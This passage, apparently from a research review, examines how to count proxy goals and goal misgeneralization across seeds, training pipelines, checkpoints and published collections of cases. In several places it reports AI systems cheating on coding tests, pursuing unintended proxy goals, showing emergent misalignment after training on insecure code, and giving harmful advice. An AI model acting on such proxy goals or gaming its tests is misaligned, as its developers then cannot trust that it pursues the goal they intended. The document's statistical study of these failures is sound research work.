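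That is a strong relationship, but it leaves 44% unexplained. Agent-8894, named after its seed, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape too. In another batch, 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background. Such a line appears in only one colour channel, so the agents had no choice of channel, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no goal misgeneralization. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split about evenly. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain this.

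These results are compatible with the earlier report of consistent behaviour across seeds. Langosco and colleagues used a red line, and most agents prefer the gem when the line is red. If 95% of agents did, ten seeds would all agree about 60% of the time. With a green line, ten seeds would probably have disagreed, and the same training procedure would have looked unreliable.

### One agent in 512

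The largest batch had 512 agents, all trained to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three grids, which gives agents more ways to detect the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair, and recorded its preference and competence for each pair. They then searched the 512 × 22 table for unusual agents, using clustering, outlier detection and simple sorting.

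Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 to strongly prefer a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If the intended goal was to reach lines, this agent had a clear proxy goal. Agent-2875 instead showed a capability failure, doing worse than an agent moving at random when both objects were lines in a single primary colour.

One agent in 512 is 0.2%, but the underlying rate is hard to estimate from a single case. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.005% to 1.1% (about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 92), so its upper end is more than 200 times its lower end.

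Even this interval is too generous, because it assumes someone chose the behaviour before looking at the data. Suppose an agent could learn any of 100 strange behaviours, and each occurs in 1 agent in 5,000. In a batch of 512, about nine of them will show up exactly once. Each will look like a 1-in-512 event, although its true rate is about a tenth of that. To get a fair estimate for Agent-439's behaviour, someone would have to train a fresh batch and count only that behaviour.

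The search can also pick up noise. Agent-6406 seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan. Its preferences were all between 45% and 50%, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek dismiss the cycle as almost certainly a statistical artefact. Agent-439's preference was strong over 1,000 levels, so such noise can't explain it.

The outlier rate also depends on how broadly one defines an outlier. The published list names ten agents from this batch, including Agent-6406. Excluding that agent, nine of 512 agents, or 1.8%, were odd in some way, nine times the rate for Agent-439's particular oddity.

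### What a handful of seeds can show

If a share p of agents has some behaviour, the chance of not seeing it in n independent seeds is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 1-in-512 behaviour and five seeds, that is (511/512)⁵, or about 99%. To have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, a researcher needs about 1,530 seeds. Training that many agents would take about 1,000 hours of computing in the simplified maze and about 61,000 hours in the original, or seven years on one processor.

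| Share of agents with the behaviour | Chance of seeing it in 5 seeds | In 100 seeds | In 512 seeds | Seeds for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 5 |
| 10% | 41% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 5% | 63% | 99% | 299 |
| 1 in 512 | 1% | 18% | 63% | About 1,530 |

If the true rate is 1 in 512, a repeat of the 512-agent experiment would have a 37% chance of producing no such agent.

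If a behaviour appears in none of n seeds, the *rule of three* puts the 95% upper limit on its frequency at about 3/n. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large. The limit is about 3% after 100 seeds without a case and about 0.6% after 512. The rule is too rough for five seeds, where the exact limit is 45%. So a team that reports that none of its five agents learned a proxy has not ruled out a training procedure that produces proxies 45% of the time.

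A few seeds are enough to detect a big difference between two training procedures. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used reinforcement learning to train a language model on coding problems that it could pass by cheating, then scored it for wider misbehaviour. In four of the nine runs, the model had first trained on documents that presented this kind of cheating as acceptable. Those four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the other five scored between 0.25 and 0.36. A permutation test gives p = 0.008, the smallest value possible with so few runs. This is good evidence that the documents raised the average score, but nine runs could easily miss a behaviour that occurs in one run in a hundred.

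Small samples also show the direction of an effect better than its size. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), the same training step increased the model's stereotyped answers with all three seeds, but the largest increase was 2.2 times the smallest.

For language models too, more testing doesn't make up for having few seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the choice of items on a 1,000-item benchmark contributed an error of about 3.4 percentage points in either direction to measured accuracy, and that variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. A study with one seed can't measure that variation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) used one seed for each combination of model and dataset, and acknowledges that its uncertainty estimates leave out much of the variation between runs.

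### Why a hundred seeds can be worth four

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often training produces proxy goals across many environments. She trains 100 agents, 25 in each of 4 environments. If nearly all the agents in each environment end up with the same goal, she has learned about only 4 environments, each checked 25 times.

Statisticians describe this overlap with a correlation, ρ, between the labels of two agents from the same environment. If ρ is 0, knowing one agent's label doesn't help predict the labels of other agents from that environment. If ρ is 1, all the agents in an environment share a label. For example, ρ is about 0.9 if 97.5% of agents have a proxy goal in half of the environments and 2.5% have one in the other half.

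With n agents in total and m seeds per environment, the *effective sample size* is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

This is the number of independent agents that would estimate the overall rate equally well. The denominator grows with m because each agent's result partly duplicates those of the m − 1 others from its environment. For 4 environments with 25 seeds each and ρ = 0.9, the result is 100 / (1 + 24 × 0.9) = 100 / 22.6, or about 4.4.

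Adding seeds barely helps. With 1,000 seeds in each of the 4 environments, the effective sample size is still about 4.4. Spreading the same 100 agents over more environments helps a lot:

| How the researcher spends 100 training runs | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 environments, 25 seeds each | 29 | 4.4 |
| 20 environments, 5 seeds each | 71 | 22 |
| 100 environments, 1 seed each | 100 | 100 |

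The last row gives the best estimate of the overall rate, but one seed per environment can't show whether agents in the same environment agree. Estimating ρ as well requires at least two seeds in some environments.

The thousand maze agents all come from one environment. At ρ = 0.9, they would count as about 1.1 independent agents for a question about environments in general. The true ρ is unknown, and we can't estimate it from a single environment, however many seeds we train, because it depends on how much environments differ from one another. The formula also assumes that environments are sampled at random, so it can't correct for choosing only games that contain a proxy.

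The seeds are still just as useful for questions about the maze itself. The 512 agents trained to reach the white line are independent draws from that training procedure, and the intervals above use all of them.

### Seeds and rival rules in language models

Since 2025, researchers have repeated this kind of experiment on language models. Most of these models don't act in an environment, so the results concern rules and skills rather than goals. But in several of the experiments, as in the maze, two rules fit the training data equally well and a later test distinguishes them.

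Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to turn statements into questions, using 80 seeds for each setting. The training questions fitted two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary verb, which is the correct rule in English. A model scores 100% on the test sentences if it follows the English rule and 0% if it follows the other one. In one setting with six-layer models, most seeds scored 100% and some scored 0%, so an average over those seeds would describe almost none of the models.

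Three-layer models trained on the same data clustered around 70%, which fits neither rule. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these models were too small to learn either. Making the models larger therefore made each one more systematic, but they did not all learn the same rule.

The effect of the seed can vary within one study. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 models to classify strings of parentheses, with 15 runs in each of 18 settings. A model could succeed in training either by counting the parentheses or by checking that they nest properly, and every model reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. Models with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the settings and the seed, but none of the 90 one-layer models learned the nesting rule.

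If half of the other 180 models had learned to check nesting, including those 90 one-layer models would lower the pooled rate from 50% to 33%. Neither figure would describe training in general, because each depends on how many shallow models Li and colleagues chose to train.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, provide a case in which the unit changes a published rate. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They trained 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each. Two models showed a significant effect on both seeds, and three showed it on only one. The rate is

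- 2 of 12 models, or 17%, if both seeds must show the effect
- 7 of 24 training runs, or 29%, if each run counts separately
- 5 of 12 models, or 42%, if one seed is enough.

Schreiber and Goldstein report the 17% and describe the effect as far from universal. That description fits all three figures, but the 17% depends on having exactly two seeds. A model that shows the effect in 90% of its runs would pass the "both seeds" test 81% of the time, but it would pass only 35% of the time if ten out of ten seeds had to show the effect. Adding seeds therefore lowers the reported rate when every seed must show the effect, and raises it when one seed is enough. The expected share of runs that show the effect does not depend on the number of seeds.

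Other evidence suggests that seeds matter little for ordinary performance. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found that accuracy was largely stable across seeds. Only two runs were outliers, both at the largest size, which is 4% of all runs but 20% of the runs at that size. Models with similar accuracy still disagreed on many individual questions, with agreement of about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

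Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of models with different seeds drift apart during training and then slowly come back together. The predictions of larger models came back together faster, and those of smaller models never did. This is some reason to expect less variation between seeds in very large models. But the study measured predictions over ordinary text, where rival rules usually agree, so models could converge there and still differ in the rare situations where the rules disagree.

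### When to count by seed

Counting agents by seed is useful for predicting what a rerun of the same training would produce, comparing two training procedures in the same environment, and looking for rare outcomes of one procedure. In each case, the rate should be reported with the number of seeds, the probe, and the cut-off for saying an agent has a preference.

If we count by environment, extra seeds only make each environment's label more reliable. Pooling the thousand maze agents would give a rate for neither one procedure nor environments in general. The six batches had different lines and backgrounds, and more than half of the agents come from the white-line batch only because Ramanauskas and Şimşek made it larger.

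Counting seeds is also the wrong way to judge a particular model. If 1% of runs produce a proxy agent, 1% is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that an unprobed model has the proxy goal. But the model either has that goal or doesn't, and probing it is more informative than training more models with different seeds. Developers usually train each of the largest models only once, so there are no other seeds to compare. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) adds that the models available to researchers are not a representative sample of possible models, because specific research or commercial interests determined which ones exist.

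Finally, anyone counting by seed has to state which random choices the seed controlled. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small models on statements about the positions of cities, changing only the seed. All finished pretraining with similar scores. They then trained each model further, or fine-tuned it, on a new task. On combinations of cities left out of the fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Only three models reached 40%, and a sample of five seeds would have missed all three about 95% of the time. A low score here means that a model lacked a skill, so it isn't evidence of a proxy goal.

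Yang and Park also fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 different seeds each. For most of the seven, changing the fine-tuning seed affected the result much less than changing the pretraining seed did. The exceptions had middling scores. This produced 98 fine-tuned models, but if ρ were 0.9 among models with the same pretraining, they would be equivalent to only about 8 independent ones.

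## Agents that share a training history: pipelines and checkpoints

Yang and Park's 98 models came in families, because many started as copies of the same pretrained model. Brown and Young also trained families of maze agents, and tested which objects each agent would go for. They used a planned set of training pipelines instead of repeating one procedure with different seeds.

In each 8 by 8 maze, the agent had to reach an object with a particular colour (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 possible objects for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained one copy on each of the eight red or black objects for another 3 million steps. They left out blue in the second stage because red and blue each occupy one colour channel, so blue goals would mostly have repeated the red results. This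 gave 96 two-stage agents, eight of which had the same object in both stages.

Another 190 agents were trained through pipelines with distractors, which are objects that earn no reward, bringing the total to 298. The paper doesn't break down the 190 by number of stages. Each pipeline had one random seed.

The tests added a new colour (green) and two new shapes (circle and hollow diamond), making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair, for a total of 27,600.

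### What the agents went for

Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system from chess. The difference between two scores predicts how often the agent will choose one object over the other. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the remaining quarter. The scores picked the object that the agent chose more often in 89.73% of these held-out pairs, leaving out near-ties. (The appendix puts the number of agents behind this figure at 297 in one place and 298 in another.)

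The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, although nothing in training required this. Brown and Young found several patterns in them:

- Shape usually outweighed colour. Crosses had the strongest pull, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. There were exceptions: an agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond cared more about red.
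- First-stage preferences persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross of another colour still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds.
- A shared feature got stronger and held back the new one. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.
- Order mattered when the two objects shared a feature. Otherwise, Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order.

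### Predicting preferences from the pipeline

Brown and Young predict these preferences with a method they call latent policy gradients. It gives each colour and each shape a value, and an object's value is the sum of its colour and shape values. The method then simulates training in stages. Each stage moves the value of its goal object towards a fixed target, and the next stage starts from the resulting values.

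A simplified version shows how this produces the patterns above. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn, every value starts at 0, and the target for the goal object is 2.

| Pipeline | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the second row, red already has a value of 1 when the second stage begins. The red cross is one point short of the target, so red and cross gain half a point each. The diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. If the two objects shared no feature, all four features would end up at 1 in either order.

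The full method also estimates how easily agents learn each feature and how training on one feature affects the others. It has 57 adjustable parameters shared by all 298 agents, whereas each agent's network has 4.8 million. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs that were not near-ties. Accuracy was 87.1% for a version that ignored the order of the stages and 77.3% for one that considered only the last stage. Knowing an agent's earlier training therefore helps a lot in predicting its preferences, but knowing the order of the stages adds little on average.

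These accuracy figures also depend on a denominator. When Brown and Young disregard episodes in which the agent reached neither object, the full method's accuracy falls from 87.7% to 79.0%. Removing those episodes can change only which pairs are left out as near-ties, meaning those where the two rates differ by less than 10 percentage points. The object the agent chose more often and the one the method predicted stay the same. For example, suppose an agent reaches one object in 4 episodes, the other in 1, and neither in 95. Across all 100 episodes, the rates differ by 3 points, so the pair is left out. Across the 5 episodes in which the agent reached an object, they differ by 60 points (80% against 20%), so the pair is included.

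### What did the designers want?

None of these results is a rate of proxy goals, because training doesn't establish what the designers wanted in most of the tests. An agent trained only on a red cross earned its reward in mazes that contained no other object. The 276 test pairs fall into five groups for that agent:

| Pair of objects | Number of pairs | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
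| The red cross and any other object | 23 | Very little, since the red cross earned the reward |
| A red object of another shape and a cross of another colour | 15 | Whether colour or shape matters |
| An object that shares one feature with the red cross and an object that shares none | 120 | Whether a partial match is worth pursuing |
| Two objects that share the same single feature with the red cross | 13 | Whether to pursue either, since they match equally well |
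| Two objects that share nothing with the red cross | 105 | Whether the agent should go to either one |

Only the first group, 8% of the pairs, includes the object that earned the reward. The question about the maze with the yellow gem and the red line also applies to the 15 pairs in the second group.

The strengths that Brown and Young estimated for each feature give a rough idea of how much this decision matters. For the shapes used in training, they are 8.9 for cross, 6.1 for ring, 6.1 for plus and 3.5 for diamond. For the colours, they are 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red and 1.6 for black. Shape is therefore the stronger feature in 10 of the 12 training objects, the exceptions being the red and blue diamonds. If each single-stage agent follows its stronger feature, the proxy share would be

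- 2 of 12, or 17%, if the designers wanted the agents to go by shape
- 10 of 12, or 83%, if they wanted them to go by colour
- 12 of 12, or 100%, if they wanted them to pursue only the exact object and ignore everything else.

These are predictions from the fitted strengths, not counts of observed choices. But all three lines describe the same agents with the same behaviour, and only the intention differs.

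A second training stage can be meant to replace the old task or to add to it. The agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a cross still tends to go to blue diamonds. This is a success if the designers wanted it to keep its old skill, but it is a proxy goal if they wanted it to go only to the cross. The proxy "go to crosses and blue diamonds" earned full reward in the second stage because no blue diamond appeared there.

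A distractor can partly show what the designers intended. If the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a blue cross, they differ only in colour, so training rewards the agent for choosing red. This gives some basis for saying that the agent should prefer a red ring to a blue cross.

### Ninety-six agents from twelve ancestors

Each of the 12 single-stage agents has eight descendants among the 96 two-stage agents. Suppose the agent trained on a blue diamond developed an unusually strong preference for diamonds because of its random seed. Its eight descendants would probably inherit some of that preference. They would look like eight separate pieces of evidence that training on a blue diamond leaves a lasting preference, even though the cause was the random seed of a single training run.

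This is a realistic concern, since Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can change an agent's preferences in a similar maze. The effective sample size of 96 agents in families of eight would be about 56 independent agents if ρ were 0.1, and about 13 if it were 0.9.

Brown and Young acknowledge that they used one seed per agent, and suggest that the many combinations of objects play a similar role to extra seeds. This is partly right. Their average for crosses, for instance, combines agents trained on black, red and blue crosses, so no single agent determines it. But one odd agent can still easily distort an average over three single-stage agents.

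Avoiding shared ancestors would have been feasible, but it would have taken 78% more training steps. Training the 108 agents without distractors took 324 million steps, and giving each of the 96 two-stage agents its own ancestor would have raised the total to 576 million. The extra steps would also have provided eight seeds for every single-stage pipeline.

Shared ancestry can also make a prediction method look more accurate than it is. Brown and Young tested their method by fitting it to three quarters of the pipelines and predicting the rest. If the split was random, almost every two-stage agent they predicted had siblings among the agents used for fitting. In a harder test, they fitted the method only to single-stage agents and predicted the two-stage ones. The average error was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for guessing that all outcomes were equally likely. This is good evidence that the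 method captures something real about how a second stage works. But the fitting data still included the ancestors of the predicted agents, so leaving out whole families would be a stricter test.

Anthropologists call this difficulty Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who described it in the nineteenth century. Two societies may share a custom because they inherited it from a common ancestor, so they may not be independent evidence about what causes the custom. One remedy is to keep a single case from each group of closely related cultures. George Murdock sorted about 1,200 peoples into roughly 200 such groups for this purpose. Doing the same here would mean keeping one descendant of each ancestor and discarding the other 84 two-stage agents.

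Linguists often keep all the data and model the families explicitly. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes a statistical model in which each language's traits have one component shared by its family and another specific to that language. For data on affixes and adpositions (words such as prepositions), this model fitted far better than one that treated languages as independent, with a log Bayes factor of about 170. A similar model of the maze agents would have one component for each ancestor. It would give more accurate margins of error, but it couldn't separate the effect of the first-stage object from that of the seed unless someone trained several ancestors on the same object.

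*PhyloLM* (2024) recovered known family relationships between language models by comparing their outputs. Most commercial agents run on models from only a few families.

### Which saved copy to count

A two-stage pipeline produces at least two agents, one at the end of each stage, and they may have different goal statuses. Suppose a developer releases the stage-one agent, which has the intended goal. After nine months, the developer replaces it with the stage-two agent, which has a proxy goal and stays in use for three months.

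| What the count covers | Proxy share |
|---|---|
| The agent at first release | 0 of 1 = 0% |
| The agent at the end of training | 1 of 1 = 100% |
| Both saved copies, weighted equally | 1 of 2 = 50% |
| Both saved copies, weighted by months in use | 3 of 12 = 25% |

The end of training is the right time to study what a pipeline produces. Weighting agents by time in use is better for estimating how often people encounter one with a proxy goal, though the weights should also reflect the number of users. If the stage-two agent had three times as many users, its share of use would rise from 25% to 50%.

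Designers' intentions can also change between stages. If they train an agent to reach diamonds and later decide they want crosses, that decision doesn't give the agent a proxy goal. A count should compare each copy's goal with what the designers wanted when they trained that copy.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tracked agents through training in their maze with the cheese and the dish. They tested each agent every 100 million steps on 256 levels that separated the two goals, using three seeds. With domain randomization, training lasted 1.5 billion steps, so each agent was tested 15 times. They found that longer training gradually ends the proxy behaviour when 0.1% of levels are distinguishing. If all three agents in that setting pursued the dish in the first four tests and the cheese from then on, the proxy share would be 3 of 3 at 200 million steps, 0 of 3 at the end, and 12 of 45, or 27%,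 across all the tests.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, by Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), describes the changes in more detail. They used a simplified version of the maze with the cheese in the corner, without inner walls. It has only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so they could examine an agent's policy in every one. In their main example, the cheese was always in the top left corner in 40% of training levels and in a random place in the other 60%. The agent went through three stages:

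1. It moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
2. It headed for the top left corner, passing through the cheese if a shortest path allowed.
3. It went straight to the cheese.

The policy stayed roughly the same within each stage and changed quickly between them. After 2,000 training updates, the agent was still heading for the corner. Elliott and colleagues point out that stopping training there would have left a "misaligned" policy if the designers wanted the agent to seek the cheese.

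They explain the stages with an idealized model of learning, in which a simple policy can beat a better but more complex one while data is scarce. The better policy takes over when the number of training episodes, n, reaches the point where

n / log n = extra complexity of the better policy ÷ regret it avoids

In the maze, if the cheese is rarely away from the corner, the cheese-seeking policy avoids less regret, so the change to it should come later. If the cheese is always in the corner, the cheese-seeking and corner-seeking policies have equal regret and the change never comes. Elliott and colleagues report experiments that fit this model's main predictions, but they have not proved that ordinary training follows it.

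Not every agent goes through the corner-seeking stage. Elliott and colleagues trained agents in 12 settings, with 14 or 15 seeds each, varying how often the cheese was in a random place and how heavily the agent discounted later rewards. In two settings, every agent skipped the corner-seeking stage, and in a third setting, some did. A researcher searching for proxy goals in checkpoints from the first two settings would find no corner-seekers, however many checkpoints each training run saved.

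The choice of checkpoints can also determine the proxy rate by itself. To measure policy complexity, Elliott and colleagues took six checkpoints from each of the three stages for 25 agents, or 450 in all. Sampling the stages equally was sensible for comparing them, but it guarantees that exactly a third of the checkpoints are in the corner-seeking stage. A proxy rate estimated from them would therefore be a third, or 67% if the first stage were also counted because moving up and left leads to the corner too. Among the 25 agents at the end of training, the rate would be zero.

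These corner-seeking checkpoints are closer to unfinished learning than to goal misgeneralization. Most training levels had the cheese in a random place, so the checkpoints' training scores were visibly below the best possible.

Researchers have also started to test language models at successive checkpoints. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) gave the same 76 tasks to 16 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model. The tasks test for instrumental convergence, the tendency to pursue things such as resources or control because they are useful for many goals. Because the tasks are fixed, a change in the score reflects a change in the model. But the 16 checkpoints come from one pipeline and are unevenly spaced. Of the 13 intermediate checkpoints from the reinforcement learning stage, 7 come from the first 275 steps and the other 6 are spread over the next 1,100.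 A behaviour present only during those first 275 steps would appear in 54% of the intermediate checkpoints but only 20% of the steps.

### A planned grid as the population

Brown and Young trained an agent for every combination of the 12 first-stage and 8 second-stage objects, whether or not the result was interesting. Once someone states the intended goal, the share of proxy agents in the grid has a clear denominator of 96 pipelines. This is an important advantage over a collection of games that people built to contain a proxy. The random seed is still a source of error, but there is no error from sampling pipelines within the grid.

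The grid also allows matched comparisons, because it contains 28 pairs of pipelines that have the same two objects in opposite orders. In 16 of these pairs, the two objects share a feature. A collection of pipelines from separate papers would rarely include both orders with everything else held constant.

The experimenters chose its proportions, however. Based on the fitted strengths above, 2 of the 12 single-stage agents should follow colour over shape. Without diamonds, the count would be 0 of 9, and with only red and blue crosses and diamonds, it would be 2 of 4. If the designers wanted the agents to go by shape, the proxy rate would be 17%, 0% or 50% depending on the grid, and nothing about mazes makes one grid more correct than the others.

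Leaving out blue in the second stage has a similar effect. Half of the two-stage agents finish on a black object, but only a third would if the grid included blue. If 10% of the agents that finish on black had a proxy goal, compared with 40% of those that finish on red or blue, the overall rate of proxy goals would be 25% in the grid that Brown and Young used and 30% in the complete one. Treating blue like red is a reasonable way to save computing time, but anyone calculating a base rate would then have to count the red results twice.

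To apply the results to pipelines that people actually use, a researcher can weight each one by how common it is:

base rate = sum over pipelines of (share of real agents from that pipeline × proxy rate for that pipeline)

If 90% of real agents finished on red and 10% on black, the same hypothetical rates would give 37%. Brown and Young released their data, so other people can choose a different intended goal and different weights. But changing the weights can't make up for pipelines missing from the grid. All the agents had the same network design and learned with the same algorithm in one or two stages. Developers of the most advanced language models typically combine pretraining, fine-tuning on examples and more than one kind of reinforcement learning.

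## Published demonstrations and incident collections

Brown and Young kept every agent in their grid, whether or not its behaviour was interesting. Most papers on goal misgeneralization, by contrast, exist because someone found an agent with a proxy goal and wrote it up. A count of papers therefore depends on what researchers publish as well as what training produces.

### Five examples and how researchers found them

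In their 2022 paper, Shah and colleagues present five main examples.

| Example | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monster Gridworld | Collect apples and avoid monsters | Collect apples and shields | Designed |
| Tree Gridworld | Chop trees sustainably | Chop trees as fast as possible | Designed |
| Evaluating Expressions | Work out a sum with as few questions as possible | Ask a question, then work out the sum | Designed |
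| Cultural Transmission | Visit coloured spheres in the right order | Follow the partner | Found in earlier work |
| InstructGPT | Be helpful, truthful and harmless | Be informative, even when harmful | Found in earlier work |

The Monster Gridworld agent trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around and shields were valuable. In 200-step tests, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and so collected fewer apples. Its behaviour fell between the intended goal and the full proxy, so whether it is counted under one or the other depends on the cut-off.

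The Tree Gridworld agent never stops learning. It gets better at chopping trees until it has destroyed most of them, then gets almost no reward for a long time, and finally learns to leave some standing. Its goal would count as "proxy" at its first peak of reward and as "intended" much later.

Evaluating Expressions used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, without further training. The prompt contained ten example dialogues, each with two unknown values that Gopher had to ask for. When the expression was 6 + 2, Gopher asked what 6 was before it answered.

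Shah and colleagues required that the model in each example behave well in training and badly in a new setting, keep visible capabilities, and score near the maximum on some non-trivial task, so that an observer could attribute a goal to it. These conditions are sensible for choosing illustrations, but they amount to a definition of a proxy goal. The proxy share among examples that meet them is therefore 100%, however rare proxy goals are among trained agents.

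InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings, is only a "possible" example of goal misgeneralization. It gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store, but OpenAI had told its raters during training to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, the same team's post accompanying the paper, explains that the model misgeneralized if the raters would have preferred a polite refusal. If they would have preferred the advice, the training signal was wrong and the failure is instead *specification gaming*. InstructGPT's trainers guessed that the raters would have disagreed with one another.

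The paper's appendices add a repeat of the CoinRun experiment, a toy program that books flights, and four image classifiers from earlier work, including one that apparently detected rulers in photographs instead of tumours. The paper therefore adds 1 case if we count papers, 4 or 5 if we count main examples, and up to 11 if we count all examples. Pooling examples from several papers would count CoinRun twice, because Langosco and colleagues had already published it. The image classifiers aren't trained agents, because they don't act in an environment.

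In the discussion of that post, Rohin Shah described from memory how much work each example took. The two found in earlier work needed no adjustment, and Evaluating Expressions worked immediately. Monster Gridworld needed a lot of adjustment. At first the agent ran away from the monsters instead of picking up shields, so the team made the monsters faster. For Tree Gridworld, the team struggled to find an algorithm that could learn the task, and eventually removed the shields.

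The team also tried "lots of other things" that were not good enough to publish. In one experiment, they suspected that a language model trained to summarize news would invent facts when it summarized essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but its behaviour seemed weird rather than like competent pursuit of a proxy goal. In the terms used here, that model had no readable goal, and any count based on the paper would omit it.

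Adjusting a set-up until it works can make proxies look more common than they are, even if every project's final version is published. Suppose each version of an environment has a 10% chance of yielding a clear proxy, and a team tries up to ten versions, stopping at the first success. If the attempts are independent, the team has a 65% chance of success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A complete record of final versions would then show proxies in about 65% of projects, although only 10% of versions yield them. Recovering the 10% figure would require a record of every version the teams tried.

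Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their examples were deliberately designed and give little evidence of how likely the failure is. For a better count, they suggest taking features that stayed fixed during training, changing them at test time, and recording what fraction of the changes expose a proxy goal. If a researcher lists 40 such features in advance and changing 6 of them exposes a proxy goal, the rate is 15%. Deciding which features to list is difficult because, as Shah and colleagues note, countless features stay fixed in any training run, including the absence of a major war and the price of clean water. Adding 60 irrelevant features to the list would cut the rate from 15% to 6% without changing the agent.

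### Public lists of positive cases

Two public lists collect examples from many teams. Victoria Krakovna, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, introduced a master list of specification gaming in *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018). She merged several existing lists and added a public form for submitting more examples. Each entry must clearly be a hack that satisfies the stated objective, not just a poor solution. In October 2022, Shah and colleagues announced a similar spreadsheet for goal misgeneralization and invited submissions.

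Google DeepMind (2020) reported that the older list had about 60 entries by April 2020 and called such behaviour "common". That may well be true, but 60 examples can't establish it without a count of the training runs they came from. The rate would be 10% if there were 600 runs and 0.001% if there were 6 million.

Neither list calls for submissions of agents that turned out as intended. Each therefore gives only the numerator of a failure rate, and an incomplete one, because some cases were never noticed or submitted. The lists also grow whenever someone adds an old case, so a longer list is not evidence that the failure has become more frequent. If the number of entries doubled while the number of trained agents rose tenfold, recorded cases per agent would fall by 80%.

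The entries in the specification gaming list come from flawed objectives, so the list can't provide even a numerator for proxy goals as defined here. Combining the lists would give a broader count of unintended behaviour, which could be useful but would need a broader definition.

These lists are still valuable as sources of counterexamples, and they show researchers which kinds of failure have occurred and what to test for.

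### How selective publication changes the share

Some published collections do include agents with the intended goal, but the mix may still be misleading. Suppose a share p of trained agents have a proxy goal. Researchers publish each proxy case with probability a and each intended case with probability b. Among N agents, there will be about apN published proxy cases and b(1 − p)N published intended cases. Dividing the published proxy cases by all published cases gives

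published proxy share = ap / (ap + b(1 − p))

For example, suppose 10% of agents have a proxy goal (p), and researchers publish results on 50% of those agents (a) and 2% of the rest (b). Out of 1,000 agents, 100 have a proxy goal, and researchers publish results on 50 of them. The other 900 have the intended goal, and researchers publish results on 18. A reader sees 68 agents, and 50 of them (74%) have a proxy goal. Every published result is correct, but the published share is more than seven times the true share of 10%.

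The same formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the number of proxy agents for each intended agent:

published odds = true odds × (a / b)

The two publication probabilities affect the observed share only through their ratio. If researchers published half as many cases of both kinds, a reader would see 34 agents instead of 68, but the share would still be 74%. Collecting more papers therefore makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

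Someone who knew the ratio could work backwards from a published share of 74%:

| How much likelier a proxy case is to be published | True proxy share |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 74% |
| 5 times | 36% |
| 25 times | 10% |
| 100 times | 3% |

Nobody has measured this ratio for goal misgeneralization. Shah's recollections suggest some selection, but a handful of remembered cases isn't enough to tell whether the ratio is 5 or 100. For the public lists, b is effectively zero, so the published share is 100% for any p above zero and can't be used to estimate p.

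The bias can also run the other way. A company might publicize the tests its product passes and not report the failures. If it published 2% of proxy cases and 50% of intended cases, a true proxy share of 10% would appear as 0.4%. A reader who combines academic papers with company announcements cannot assume that the two biases cancel out.

Agents with no readable goal complicate the formula further. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents have a proxy goal, 600 have the intended goal and 300 have no readable goal. If researchers publish the first two kinds at the same rates as before and never publish the third, the literature will contain 50 proxy agents and 12 intended ones. Proxy agents will make up 81% of the published agents, compared with 14% of the agents that have a readable goal and 10% of all agents.

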